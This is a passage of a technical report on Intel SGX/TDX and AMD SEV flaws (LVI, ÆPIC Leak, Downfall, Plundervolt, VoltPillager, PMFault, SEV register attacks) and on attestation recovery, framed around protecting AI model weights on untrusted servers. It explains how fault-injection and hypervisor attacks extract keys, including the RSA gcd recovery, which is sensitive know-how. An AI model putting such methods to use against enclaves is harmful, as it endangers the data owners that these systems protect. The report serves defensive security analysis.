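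SGX's privacy features made this worse. Its original attestation system, Enhanced Privacy ID, uses group signatures, which prove that a genuine Intel processor signed a statement without revealing which one. Van Bulck and colleagues warn that one stolen key could therefore support any number of fake machines, which customers could not tell from real ones until Intel revoked the key.

To protect itself, a lab therefore has to patch its own servers and make its verifier reject keys from every machine that could have leaked them.

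### Load Value Injection: a repair left to compilers

Load Value Injection (LVI) feeds the attacker's data to the victim, the reverse of Foreshadow and CacheOut, which moved secret data from the victim to the attacker. The attacker places chosen data in one of the processor's internal buffers, then uses control of the page tables to make one of the enclave's own reads fail. Before the processor reports the failure, it may briefly give the enclave the attacker's data instead of the correct value. The enclave's next instructions then run on false data and may access memory in a way that reveals a secret.

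The damage happens while the enclave is running, so clearing the cache when it exits does not help. Almost any read from memory could fail. The general remedy is to place a barrier after each vulnerable read, which makes the processor wait for the true value before it continues. Compilers can insert these barriers automatically.

Intel's table lists software tools for SGX as the fix for affected SGX chips. Developers had to rebuild their enclaves with those tools, and an operator could not protect an old enclave by installing a BIOS update. The barriers also slowed enclaves down, because they prevent much of the work that modern processors do ahead of time to run faster. The researchers who discovered LVI measured enclaves running between 2 and 19 times slower with full protection. The slowdown depends on how often a program reads memory, so a program that constantly reads model weights would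 be poorly suited to this fix.

LVI also changed what an attestation could prove. *SGX.Fail*, a survey of attacks on SGX by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, describes a status that warns a verifier that an enclave needs its own software protection. The processor cannot detect whether the developer has added it, so the verifier has to check the enclave's fingerprint and accept only versions that the developer built with the barriers.

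Later cores made the barriers unnecessary, but a higher generation number does not guarantee a better-protected core. Intel lists the Ice Lake server chips as unaffected by LVI. Rocket Lake, sold as an 11th-generation desktop chip and in some small servers, still needs the software fix for an LVI variant in which the processor supplies zeros in place of the correct data. The 10th-generation Ice Lake laptop chips do not need that fix.

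### ÆPIC Leak and Downfall

ÆPIC Leak exploited the interrupt controller, the part of the processor that handles signals to interrupt a core's work, rather than speculative execution. Software reads the controller's settings through a range of memory addresses. As defuse.ca's *Risk Analysis of Intel's SGX and Other TEEs* (2023) explains, each setting takes up only 4 bytes, with unused space between settings. Reading that space could return leftover data from the processor's caches, including data from enclaves. With some further steps, the discoverers could copy an enclave's memory and registers and obtain the keys for forging attestations.

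Intel lists the older Skylake, Whiskey Lake and Comet Lake designs as unaffected by the flaw, but Ice Lake and Rocket Lake as affected because of the risk to SGX. Ice Lake servers need both microcode and software fixes. Sapphire Rapids, the next generation of server chips, has a fix built into the hardware, but it still needs software support.

Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues showed the danger on the Secret network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its contracts private. Intel had not yet updated attestation to exclude machines vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak and a related set of flaws. The researchers registered a Rocket Lake server with the network and extracted a 32-byte secret shared by all its enclaves. With this secret they could derive the keys to every contract's private data, but they tested the attack only on their own transactions.

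Downfall brought back the problem of leaky buffers by exploiting "gather", an instruction that collects values from scattered places in memory and is useful in heavy numerical work. When the processor ran gather speculatively, it could pass on leftover data from a buffer that other programs on the core had used. Intel's microcode blocks this, but Intel estimated that some workloads could run up to 50% slower, while programs that rarely use gather would slow down little.

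Downfall affected a long series of Intel designs, including Skylake, Whiskey Lake, Comet Lake, Cooper Lake, Ice Lake and Rocket Lake. Intel lists Alder Lake on the desktop and Sapphire Rapids in servers as unaffected. The flaw remained through several redesigns that removed other leaks, which suggests that Intel fixed the known attacks without finding all the similar ones.

### What the new cores removed and what they added

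In Intel's table, "Not affected" can mean either that a chip never had the flaw or that Intel fixed it in hardware. "Hardware + software" means the repair is in the chip but software must support or enable it. Intel may drop chips from the table when it stops servicing them, and it may not evaluate those chips for new flaws, so a chip's absence is not evidence that it is safe. Stepping B of Coffee Lake S, for example, is missing from the current edition.

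An "unaffected" server chip may also be useless for comparison because it does not offer SGX. Cooper Lake, a 3rd-generation Xeon, is immune to Foreshadow and CacheOut, but Intel plans no mitigation on it for the LVI variant that supplies zeros. Intel explains in a footnote that it is releasing LVI fixes only for SGX software, which implies that Cooper Lake has no SGX to protect. Ice Lake servers are also labeled "3rd-generation Xeon" but do support SGX, as Intel's note on ÆPIC Leak shows. Immunity to Foreshadow would therefore have helped someone running an enclave only on Ice Lake, not on Cooper Lake.

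The table below shows how six flaws affect selected chips. "Free" means Intel lists the chip as "not affected". The last column covers Reptar, a flaw in how the processor handles redundant parts of an instruction. Reptar is not a cache leak like the others, but it is included because a new core needed a repair that older ones did not.

| Chip | Foreshadow | CacheOut | LVI | Downfall | ÆPIC Leak | Reptar |
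|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skylake Xeon E3 | Microcode and software | Microcode | SGX software tools | Microcode | Free | Free |
| Whiskey Lake, stepping C | Free | Microcode | SGX software tools | Microcode | Free | Free |
| Cooper Lake Xeon, apparently without SGX | Free | Free | None planned for one variant | Microcode | Free | Free |
| Ice Lake Xeon | Free | Free | Free | Microcode | Microcode and software | Microcode |
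| Sapphire Rapids Xeon | Free | Free | Free | Free | Hardware and software | Microcode |
| Emerald Rapids Xeon | Free | Free | Free | Free | Hardware and software | Free |
| Granite Rapids Xeon | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free |

Ice Lake is the clearest example of new cores removing some flaws and adding others. A company that moved its enclaves there from Skylake would no longer have been exposed to Foreshadow, CacheOut and LVI. It would still have been exposed to Downfall, and newly exposed to ÆPIC Leak and Reptar, which did not affect Skylake. The move was still worthwhile, since Ice Lake needed neither the hyper-threading restriction for Foreshadow nor the slow compiler barriers for LVI. But the company would have needed to keep installing microcode and checking versions in attestation.

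Sapphire Rapids removed Downfall but still needs microcode for Reptar. Sapphire Rapids and Ice Lake also need microcode and a BIOS change for a flaw in access to trusted-execution settings. Emerald Rapids has neither problem, but it needs microcode for a branch-prediction flaw that Intel added to the table more recently.

Granite Rapids, sold as Xeon 6, currently needs no microcode for any flaw in Intel's table. That is a good reason to prefer it for new machines, but weaker evidence that no further leaks will be found. Whiskey Lake had all the known protections when CacheOut broke it, and researchers have had less time to examine Granite Rapids than the older chips.

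## Plundervolt: closing a flaw by switching off a feature

Intel dealt with most of the SGX data leaks by leaving the leaky circuits in use and clearing or blocking the data around them. For Plundervolt, it instead locked the control that the attack relied on, which let software lower the processor's voltage. Intel could do this because computers run well without that control. The circuits still make mistakes when the voltage is too low, and researchers soon found other ways to lower it.

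### How a low voltage reveals a key

A processor's power use rises with its clock frequency and with the square of its voltage. To save power, chips run close to the lowest voltage that works and adjust it as the load changes. Below a certain voltage, signals travel through the circuits too slowly, and the processor may store a result before the correct answer has arrived. Intel's Core processors had an undocumented interface that let the operating system change the voltage.

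Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, in *Plundervolt*, turned this interface against SGX. The attack needs only the standard attacker's powers and works as follows.

1. The attacker lowers the voltage slightly just before the enclave starts a calculation. Too small a drop has no effect and too large a drop crashes the machine, so finding the right level takes some trial and error.

2. The enclave gets a wrong answer. The researchers could not disturb additions, but multiplications and encryption steps did go wrong, probably because their signals pass through longer chains of circuitry.

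3. The enclave carries on with the wrong answer. SGX checks whether anyone has tampered with its data in memory, but this error happens inside the processor, before the result reaches memory, so the check finds nothing amiss.

4. The attacker restores the voltage, collects the faulty output and works backwards from it to the key.

The last step is easiest to see with RSA, a common method for signing and decrypting data. An RSA private key depends on two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, whose product *n* is public. To save time, many programs compute a signature in two halves, one using *p* and one using *q*, and then combine them. Suppose a fault spoils only the *p* half. The correct signature *y* and the faulty one *y′* then differ by a multiple of *q* that is not a multiple of *p*, so

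*q* = gcd(*y* − *y′*, *n*),

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. A computer finds this almost instantly, and dividing *n* by *q* gives *p*. A variant of the method needs only the faulty signature.

Murdock and colleagues needed only one faulty result to recover a full 2048-bit RSA key from an enclave that used Intel's own cryptographic library. They also extracted a 128-bit key for AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, by comparing a correct and a faulty encryption of the same input. The whole AES attack took a couple of minutes.

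Faults can also compromise code that does no cryptography. Programs often use multiplication to calculate where an item is stored in memory. In a test enclave with no bugs, the researchers corrupted such a multiplication so that the enclave looked up its list of approved software authors in the attacker's memory instead of its own. They also made SGX's built-in key derivation produce wrong keys, but did not investigate whether those keys could reveal the processor's permanent secret.

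The Plundervolt attack worked on every SGX-capable processor tested, from Skylake to a refreshed version of Coffee Lake. Older Core chips also let software lower the voltage, but they have no SGX to attack. On the one Broadwell Xeon server chip tested, the software interface did not appear to change the voltage. Intel (2019) lists the 6th to 10th generations of Core processors as affected, along with the Xeon E3 and Xeon E lines for small servers. The larger Xeon Scalable chips had a separate flaw in their voltage controls, which Intel's *2019.2 IPU* (2019) describes only as a way to disrupt the machine.

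### Locking the control and proving it is locked

Murdock and colleagues reported the flaw on 7 June 2019. Two other research groups sent Intel papers on it that August, and Intel announced the fix on 10 December.

The fix combines a BIOS update that disables the voltage interface at startup with a microcode update that includes the interface's state in SGX's attestation. The attestation matters because a hostile operator could skip the BIOS update. With the microcode installed, Intel's attestation service returns "configuration needed" for a machine on which the interface is still enabled. As with the hyper-threading setting, disabling the interface also changes the machine's keys, so enclave owners had to encrypt their stored secrets again.

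Intel depended on computer makers to deliver the BIOS half of the fix, and it tells customers that it cannot control when those makers release their updates. *VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020), which describes a later attack on the same weakness through the hardware, reports that two of three machines checked with the newest available BIOS still let software lower the voltage. The third, a small Intel computer, had a new BIOS option to turn this off. A lab could have waited on a motherboard maker long after Intel had finished its own work, but it could at least have seen from the attestation status that it should not send its key.

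Switching the interface off was crude, and Murdock and colleagues considered several alternatives that would have kept it:

- The processor could restore the normal voltage whenever it enters an enclave. Intel's older TXT security feature makes a similar check before it starts protected code. But SGX runs enclaves alongside hostile software, and the cores share one voltage supply, so an attacker on another core could lower the voltage after the check. Voltage changes are also slow by a processor's standards, so waiting for one at every entry would cost a lot of time.
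- Intel could permit only voltages known to be safe. The safe level depends on frequency and temperature, and it differed between chips with the same model number. It may also shift as a chip ages. Intel would have had to test each chip much more thoroughly.
- The processor could run each enclave twice and stop if the results differ, which takes up hardware that could be doing other work.
- Developers could add checks to their enclaves. Checking an RSA signature before releasing it is cheap, but checking AES by decrypting the result doubles the running time.

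Murdock and colleagues single out machine learning as a kind of program where checking every vulnerable multiplication would take a lot of extra computation. Running a model consists largely of multiplications, so a software repair would have suited AI work badly. Locking the interface did not slow enclaves down.

### What users gave up

Locking the interface hurt people who had used it to make their computers cooler, quieter or more power-efficient. Even a slight reduction in voltage noticeably reduces heat, which matters in laptops and data centres. Intel says the flaw is a security problem only on machines with SGX enabled, but a manufacturer that locked the interface for everyone also took it away from owners who never used SGX. When customers asked whether they could still overclock (run the chip faster than its rated speed), Intel referred them to their computer's manufacturer. According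 to ArchWiki, the Arch Linux documentation site, users of older Intel machines can usually get around the lock.

Intel later introduced a narrower restriction on 12th-generation Core and newer processors. According to Intel's *What Is Undervolt Protection and How Does It Affect Overclocking*, it prevents software from lowering the voltage below the level set at startup. Users can still choose a lower starting level if their BIOS offers the option. The protection is on by default, but users can disable it in the BIOS on some unlocked desktop chips. The laptop maker XMG recalls that one 12th-generation series allowed voltage adjustment again in 2022, before the industry began to restrict it again around the end of that year.

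Undervolt Protection restores some of the control over voltage that owners had lost, but it suits an ordinary computer better than an enclave, because anyone who controls the BIOS can set the starting voltage.

### VoltPillager: the same fault through two wires

Since Skylake, a separate chip on the motherboard, called a voltage regulator, has supplied the processor's voltage. The processor sends it requests over a few wires, and the regulator does not check where they came from. Chen and colleagues built a device for about $30 that connects to two of the wires and sends its own requests. This bypasses the interface Intel had locked, so the attack works on a fully patched machine.

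With software voltage control switched off, they repeated the RSA attack on an enclave and again recovered the private key. They also extracted an AES key from an unmodified sample enclave that Microsoft publishes for developers. Getting a usable fault took less than 15 seconds, and computing the key from it took about two minutes.

The hardware device was also more precise than the software attack. It could make shorter, deeper voltage drops and cause a fault in a target calculation after far fewer repetitions. The researchers also found a new kind of fault, in which the processor briefly delays a write to memory and the next instruction reads the old value. In a test enclave, this let a program write past a limit it had just checked. They later produced the same fault from software on an unpatched laptop.

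Chen and colleagues reported the attack on 13 March 2020. Intel replied on 5 May that opening the case and tampering with the hardware "is out of scope for SGX threat model". It added that the Plundervolt patches were never meant to stop hardware attacks, and it took no further action.

That answer would have surprised many SGX users in 2020, who could reasonably have expected more. Chen and colleagues cite several research systems that relied on SGX to keep data safe from a cloud company with access to its own servers, and Microsoft was advertising SGX as protection against malicious insiders. Murdock and colleagues had also written that SGX's threat model includes attackers with physical access. Other vendors have since placed similar limits on their protection against physical attacks.

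A repair would also have been difficult. Authenticating the messages to the regulator would not be enough, because an attacker could replace the regulator or drive its output directly. The processor would have to detect the low voltage itself. Its voltage readings refresh only about a thousand times a second, so they can miss a harmful drop that lasts a few hundredths of a millisecond. Chen and colleagues therefore suggested dedicated monitoring circuits, like those in smartcards, for future processors. AMD's processors also use an external regulator, and the glitch on AMD's security processor exploited the same basic weakness.

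### PMFault: back to software

Intel's position is harder to accept because an attacker can still lower the voltage on some servers without opening the case, as Chen and Oswald (2023) showed in *PMFault*. Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely. On a widely used Supermicro motherboard, this controller could also send commands to the voltage regulator. Weaknesses in the controller's software let an attacker with full control of the server's operating system use that connection to lower the voltage.

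Chen and Oswald produced faults in an SGX enclave on a Xeon server and recovered RSA keys. Of 253 automated attempts over about nine hours, 66 yielded the key. SGX attestation could not reveal the problem because it does not cover the management controller or its firmware. A server could therefore report that its voltage interface was locked while the operator lowered the voltage by another route.

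The standard attacker can do all of this, so Intel could not dismiss it as physical tampering. Intel checked whether the report applied to its own server motherboards, found them unaffected and did not comment on what the attack meant for SGX. Supermicro acknowledged the problem and was looking into fixes for the affected generation. Its next generation, designed before the report, already blocked the attack by checking the controller's firmware signatures and filtering commands to the regulator. The permanent improvement here came with a new motherboard, although the errors occurred in the processor.

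Murdock and colleagues had warned of this in 2019. They thought Intel's lock might not fix the root cause, since other power and clock controls could have the same effect. Disabling a feature is a fast and complete repair only if attackers have no other way to cause the fault, and voltage can also be changed through parts made by other companies. Chen and Oswald note that even a plug-in card with compromised firmware could reach the voltage regulator on some boards, though that connection is off by default on the board they studied.

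### Fault detection in later chips

Intel added a fault detector to later products, but not where an enclave needs it. In August 2022, Intel announced the detector, called the Tunable Replica Circuit and first delivered with 12th-generation Core processors. The circuit sends a signal down a chain of components with a known delay. If the voltage drops, the signal arrives late and the circuit raises an alarm. It can also detect some attacks that use the clock, temperature or electromagnetic pulses.

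The detector protects the Converged Security and Management Engine, the chipset processor whose boot ROM flaw Intel had to work around with firmware. Nemiroff and Tokunaga (2022) explain in *Tunable Replica Circuit for Fault-Injection Detection* that it monitors only the power and clock entering that engine. When it detects a glitch, it resets the engine and leaves the rest of the system running. The detector does not detect voltage drops in the main cores, where enclaves and confidential virtual machines run.

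Within the engine, the detector appears to work well. Intel's first calibration missed some glitches, but after adjustment the circuit detected glitches of every length tested, with no false alarms. Riscure, a security company Intel hired to attack the circuit, could not cause an undetected fault. The circuit can miss glitches when voltage and clock frequency rise together.

Intel could presumably build similar detectors into its server cores. Each detector needs its own circuitry and a setting burned into the chip at the factory, so an update could not add one to processors already in use.

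## Making a patch count: renewing attestation after a flaw

A patch does little for a lab whose weights run on someone else's server until the lab's verifier rejects servers that lack it. A hostile operator can skip the update, and even an honest one may take months to install it. The process for enforcing updates is called TCB recovery. The vendor fixes the flaw and issues new attestation credentials, and verifiers then reject unpatched machines. Intel's version is the best documented, but its last step is weak because verifiers using Intel's default reference data now accept unpatched machines for a year after a flaw becomes public.

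### From new microcode to a refused machine

An Intel recovery runs roughly as follows.

1. Intel releases an update with a higher security version number. Each updatable part of the TCB has its own number, including the microcode and the TDX module, which is Intel's software for managing confidential virtual machines. Scott_R_Intel, a moderator on Intel's customer forum, explains in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* that a running processor rejects microcode with a lower number than it already has. After a reboot, however, an operator can still load an old version.

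2. The operator installs the update. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists the method for each flaw and chip. With a suitable hypervisor, the operator can replace the TDX module without a restart. The operating system can load some SGX fixes, after which the operator closes all enclaves and runs an instruction that raises the version number. Other microcode has to come inside a new BIOS, so the operator must wait for the server maker.

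3. The chip derives new keys from its root key and the new version number, using a one-way function with the same effect as AMD's chain of hashes. Anati (2016), in *TEE*, a set of Intel slides, notes that patched machines can still compute their older keys, so they can read data they stored before the update.

4. Intel certifies the new attestation credentials. If the BIOS changed, the operator first has to register the machine with Intel again, according to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*.

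5. Intel publishes new reference data, a signed record for each processor type that shows which combinations of version numbers are current.

6. Verifiers download the new record and refuse machines that fall short of it.

The BIOS requirement in step 2 has caused much of the delay. Under SGX's original attestation system, the processor derived its keys before the operating system started. Microcode that arrived later could block an attack but could not raise the version number, so the machine still failed attestation. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues compared six SGX flaws and found that Microsoft had released updates for three of them within a week of disclosure, but those updates did not change a machine's attestation status. The BIOS versions took a typical manufacturer 52 days. Intel has since added the instruction in step 2 for its newer attestation system, but many fixes still need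 a BIOS update.

### Reading one Intel record

The table below shows the start of a record that Intel issued in January 2023 for Ice Lake server processors.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| id | SGX | The technology the record covers |
| version | 3 | The format of the record |
| issueDate | 5 January 2023 | When Intel issued this copy |
| nextUpdate | 4 February 2023 | When the copy expires |
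| fmspc | 00606a000000 | The processor type, including family, model and stepping |
| pceId | 0000 | The Intel enclave that certifies the machine's attestation key |
| tcbType | 0 | The method for comparing version numbers |
| tcbEvaluationDataNumber | 13 | The recovery that this record reflects |
| tcbLevels, first number | 7 | Microcode loaded by the BIOS |
| tcbLevels, second number | 9 | Microcode loaded later, for SGX |
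| tcbLevels, third number | 3 | A module for Intel's secure-launch feature |
| tcbLevels, fourth number | 3 | Another part of the BIOS |

Each level in the record has a date, a status such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate", and 17 version numbers, though some positions are unused. Intel signs the whole record so that nobody can lower a requirement without being detected.

The verifier starts with the newest level and checks whether each of the machine's numbers is at least as high as the number listed. If any is too low, the verifier moves to the next level down. The machine receives the status of the first level it satisfies.

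The owner of one Ice Lake server updated its BIOS, microcode and attestation software, but attestation still reported the server as out of date. Its first number was 4, and the record required 7. The likely cause was old microcode in the BIOS, which would not have shown up in the microcode version the operating system had loaded. In August 2023, after the disclosure of Downfall (the leak through the "gather" instruction), Intel raised the requirement for the same processor type to 12.

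### Twenty-one recoveries

Intel aims for two recoveries a year and numbers them in sequence. It reached number 18 in November 2024, 19 in May 2025, 20 in August 2025 and 21 in February 2026. In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed three more flaws that its own employees had found in the TDX module. Two of the flaws could expose data. Intel usually raises the required versions after such a fix, so a lab can expect another recovery.

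Newer chips still need these recoveries. Granite Rapids had none of the data leaks in the earlier comparison of SGX chips, but it needed new microcode in its BIOS for recovery 20 and a new TDX module for recovery 21. Neither recovery affected Ice Lake servers, which offer SGX but not TDX. Recovery 21 concerned only TDX, so a lab that runs models in confidential virtual machines should plan for regular recoveries even on the latest hardware.

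### How the grace period grew to a year

Intel has always given operators some time before marking their machines as out of date, explaining that an immediate change could cut off a large share of a service's users. In the original SGX system, Intel made this decision through its own attestation service, so everyone had the same grace period. In the newer system, each customer downloads the reference data and checks attestations itself. Customers can choose the "early" data, available from the day of disclosure, or the "standard" data, which comes later and is the default.

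At first the difference was small. Intel disclosed Downfall on 8 August 2023 and offered the early data immediately. *Important SGX update*, a notice by amela, warned operators on the Oasis blockchain that enforcement would begin on 19 September, six weeks after the disclosure. Intel's guidance on grace periods gives the usual delay as six to eight weeks.

*Act now* (Beekman, 2025), written for the security company Fortanix, reports that outdated data stayed valid for up to six months after the March 2024 recovery, and that Intel then extended the period to twelve months. Intel's published dates confirm the twelve-month policy, but Beekman is the only source for the six-month figure.

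| Recovery | New data on request | New data by default |
|---|---|---|
| Downfall | 8 August 2023 | 19 September 2023 |
| March 2024 | 12 March 2024 | Up to six months later |
| 18 | 12 November 2024 | 12 November 2025 |
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

On this schedule, a verifier that uses Intel's default in December 2026 will still treat a TDX machine without the February 2026 fixes as up to date. The lab would see a valid signature, a genuine Intel chip and an up-to-date status ten months after the flaw became public.

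Asking for the early data did not fully solve the problem. Beekman points out that the old and new records were both valid and signed by Intel, so a verifier that relied on the signature alone could not tell which was newer. Whoever supplied the record could therefore supply the old one. This matters if the operator runs the server that stores these records, because the operator is the party the lab is trying to check.

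Fortanix raised this with Intel in September 2024. In April 2025, Intel began publishing a signed list of evaluation data numbers, the counter in the record above. A verifier can now compare the number in a record with the latest number on the list and reject a record that is too old. Customers can also request the data for a particular recovery. This helps when a second recovery happens within the twelve months, because an operator may have finished only the first.

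A lab that wants to protect weights should ask for the early data, fetch it without going through the operator, and set its own minimum evaluation number. But if the lab requires the newest level on disclosure day, no available machine may qualify. Intel's *Platform TCB* gives a sample policy that accepts an out-of-date machine for seven months after the date of its TCB level. That may be reasonable for a service whose secrets soon lose their value. It is hard to justify for model weights once the details of an attack are public, because the operator needs only one successful session to copy them.

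Verifiers can also cause delays by accident. Each record normally expires after 30 days, and a verifier that stores records may keep using an old one until it expires. Intel's verification library can accept expired records if the customer configures it to ignore their date.

### When enforcement slipped

Intel had planned to start enforcing one set of SGX fixes on 19 July 2022 but postponed this, aiming to start no later than 18 April 2023. It cited feedback from partners and malfunctions on some affected products. The fixes still worked, but remote users could not yet require them.

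ÆPIC Leak's discoverers told Intel about the flaw in December 2021 and published it, with working attack code, on 9 August 2022. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the website for van Schaik and colleagues' survey, records that Intel had scheduled the recovery for 7 March 2023, seven months after publication. The researchers' attack on the Secret network showed what an attacker could do in the meantime, and Intel brought the date forward to 29 November 2022. Popular SGX servers and desktops had to wait until January 2023. Intel was evidently able to move faster than planned, so a large customer may benefit from pressing for an earlier date.

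In 2025 Intel made the opposite mistake. From mid-May, its early data for recovery 19 required a BIOS update on machines where microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough. Intel called this an "implementation oversight" and scheduled a correction on 8 August for three processor families, with others to follow. For almost three months, a strict verifier could have rejected properly patched machines. Such errors give operators a reason to ask for looser policies.

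Intel's verification library has also returned incomplete lists of the security advisories that apply to a machine. The fault first appeared with recovery 18, continued into recovery 20 and mainly concerned the TDX module. The overall status stayed correct, so this fault did not affect labs that checked it. A lab that refused machines only for particular advisories could have accepted vulnerable ones.

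Once a processor reaches the end of its servicing lifetime, Intel's newest data will not give it a positive attestation result from the next recovery onwards, and the only remedy is a new machine.

### Revoking a single stolen key

Raising a version number works when an update can fix the flaw, but it doesn't identify a fully patched machine whose key somebody has stolen. In that case, the vendor adds the machine's certificate to a revocation list, and verifiers reject any attestation that depends on that certificate.

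For TEE.fail, the memory-interposer attack, researchers built a bot that produced false attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel then updated its revocation lists and told customers to download copies newer than 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025. A verifier using an older copy would still accept the bot's forgeries, as the sample tool supplied with the bot did.

This case was easy because the researchers announced what they had done. Someone who stole a key to obtain model weights would keep quiet, and Intel can't revoke a key it doesn't know was stolen. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's forum, Elod warns that someone could extract a key from a processor, sell the processor second-hand, and use the key months or years later.

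A later recovery might make such a key useless, since the patched chip would derive a new one that the thief could not calculate from the old. But this works only if the thief has just the derived key and no further access to the machine. Verifiers must also stop accepting the old level, so the twelve-month delay applies again.

### AMD's version numbers

AMD's SEV-SNP works similarly until the last step. Its attestation reports give separate version numbers for the boot loader, the security processor's operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode. Since those numbers help determine the signing key, a patched chip needs a new certificate from AMD.

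Intel and AMD differ mainly in who decides that a version is too old. Intel publishes a signed record with a status for each level. AMD lists minimum values in its security advisories, and the customer enters them in its own verifier. With AMD, a lab can therefore refuse old versions from the day an advisory appears, without overriding a vendor default. But a lab that misses the advisory will keep accepting vulnerable machines indefinitely, whereas Intel's default data would reflect the flaw after a year.

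AMD's numbers also don't reflect every fix, such as the EPYC 7003 fix that showed up only in a separate status bit. Operators may wait longer for AMD updates than for Intel's. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues found that new microcode took a median of 98 days to reach BIOS updates for AMD products, compared with 61 for Intel. They could not explain the difference, and the figures cover all microcode updates, including those unrelated to security.

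### Secrets that have already leaked

TCB recovery protects secrets that a lab has not yet sent. It cannot retrieve a secret an attacker has already copied, and it may not protect one still encrypted on the attacker's disk.

Each machine that joined the Secret network received the master key and stored it in encrypted form. The network's developers stopped new registrations on 4 October 2022, three days after the researchers contacted them and eight weeks after ÆPIC Leak became public. Anyone who had registered a vulnerable machine before then could keep it unpatched, disconnect it, and extract the key at any time. The developers estimated that 4% of the registered machines were potentially vulnerable, although SGX.Fail notes that a careful attacker could have avoided being counted. The developers began work on a way to change the master key, but this would protect only future transactions,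 because copies of past ones were already public.

Model weights present the same problem if the operator keeps the encrypted files and a sealed copy of their key. The lab can encrypt its next model with a new key and release that key only to patched machines. But the old key will still open the old files, and the operator can keep an unpatched server for as long as it takes to extract that key.

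## AMD SEV: design gaps closed only by SEV-ES and SEV-SNP chips

TCB recovery works only if the vendor has a patch to enforce. AMD had none for the main weaknesses of its first confidential virtual machines, because the chips worked as designed and the design lacked several protections against a hostile hypervisor. AMD added those protections first with SEV-ES (Encrypted State), which protects a virtual machine's registers, and then with SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging), which stops host software from altering or rearranging the virtual machine's memory. SEV-SNP needs a third-generation EPYC processor or later, so no update could bring it to older servers.

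### What the first SEV encrypted

SEV gives each virtual machine its own encryption key. The AMD Secure Processor generates the key and loads it into the memory controller, which encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. No software on the main cores can read the key. Each virtual machine marks each page as private or shared with the host, since it needs some shared memory for network and disk traffic.

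AMD promised a lot for this design. Kaplan, Powell and Woller (2021), in *AMD Memory Encryption*, an updated edition of AMD's 2016 design paper, assume an attacker who may run malware in the hypervisor. They write that even a malicious administrator at a cloud data centre could not access a virtual machine's data. But the design left three gaps:

- Registers hold the values a processor is working on. Whenever a virtual machine stopped running, for example because of an interrupt, the processor handed control to the hypervisor. This is called an exit. At each exit, the hypervisor could read and change the virtual machine's registers, including the one that determines which instruction runs next.
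- Memory had no integrity protection. The hypervisor could not decrypt a private page, but it could overwrite the page, copy parts of it elsewhere or put an old version back, and the virtual machine had no reliable way to notice.
- The hypervisor controlled half of the address translation. A virtual machine keeps its own encrypted page tables, but these lead only to "guest addresses". A second set of tables, which the hypervisor maintains, translates guest addresses into locations in real memory.

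AMD left out integrity protection for a practical reason. SGX, which had to protect only small enclaves, stores a check value for each block of enclave memory, and this takes up space and slows the machine. AMD relied on the encryption itself. An altered encrypted block decrypts to random data, which will probably crash a virtual machine that uses it. In *SEVurity*, Wilke, Wichelmann and colleagues (2020) later showed how an attacker could avoid producing random data.

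### Reading memory through the registers

Hetzelt and Buhren (2016), in *Security Analysis of Encrypted Virtual Machines*, analysed SEV from AMD's documents before any chip with the feature was on sale. They tested their attacks on an older AMD desktop processor, using an ordinary virtual machine in place of an encrypted one. The attacks relied only on powers that, according to the documents, the hypervisor would keep under SEV.

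Hetzelt and Buhren's first attack makes the virtual machine decrypt its own memory. During an exit, the hypervisor changes the saved registers so that the virtual machine resumes at an instruction in its own kernel that copies four bytes of the hypervisor's choice from memory into a register. The next instruction causes another exit, and the hypervisor reads the decrypted bytes from the register. It can repeat this for as much memory as it wants, then restore the original registers so that the virtual machine carries on normally. Their second attack uses the same method to rewrite the virtual machine's page tables and turn off its encryption.

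SEV-ES stops both attacks. Kaplan (2017) explains in *Protecting VM Register State with SEV-ES* that the processor encrypts all the registers with the virtual machine's key at every exit. It also computes a check value from them and stores it in memory that no software on the main cores can reach. Before resuming, the processor checks the registers against this value and does not resume the virtual machine if they differ. The hypervisor therefore cannot read the registers, change them or restore an older set.

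The hypervisor still needs some register values, for instance to emulate a hardware device for the virtual machine. Under SEV-ES, an operation that needs these values first triggers an exception inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine's operating system then copies only the necessary values to a shared page, and it can inspect the hypervisor's reply before accepting it. SEV-ES therefore required new code in both the hypervisor and the virtual machine's operating system.

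Kaplan's paper is dated 17 February 2017, about two months after Hetzelt and Buhren first posted their analysis. AMD had probably been working on SEV-ES for much longer, because processors released that year could run it.

Hetzelt and Buhren designed a third attack to work despite SEV-ES. The hypervisor waits for a user to log in with the right password and keeps the encrypted page that contains the password. The attacker then tries to log in with any password, and the hypervisor changes its page tables so that the virtual machine checks the stored page instead. This worked for 505 of 2,155 observed logins, or 23%. A password could be at any of four positions within its page, and the attack worked only if the user's password and the attacker's were at the same position. A failed attempt ended only that login, so the attacker could wait for the next user and try again.

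### Which EPYC chips could run SEV-ES

AMD's documents are inconsistent about which EPYC generation introduced SEV-ES. *Confidential Computing with AMD SEV-SNP* (Singh, 2021), a set of AMD slides, lists it for both the first and second generations. An AMD product table lists it as new in the second generation, the EPYC 7002 series, and VMware supports it only from that series onwards.

The best evidence that Singh is right is that Wilke and colleagues ran SEV-ES on a first-generation EPYC 7401P. AMD had released that model together with another first-generation chip, the 7251, so it was not a late addition. They also had an EPYC Embedded 3151, but its BIOS did not yet support SEV-ES. First-generation chips seem to have been capable of SEV-ES, but a particular server might lack the BIOS or hypervisor to use it.

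Software caused most of the delay, leaving many customers exposed to the register attacks on chips that already had SEV-ES. In April 2020, Wilke and colleagues reported that the standard Linux kernel still did not include SEV-ES. That September, more than three and a half years after Kaplan's paper, AMD (2020) announced support in VMware's vSphere, a widely used hypervisor. Singh lists Linux 5.10 as the first version that could run inside an SEV-ES virtual machine and 5.11 as the first that could host one.

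### SEVered: a web server that gives away its own memory

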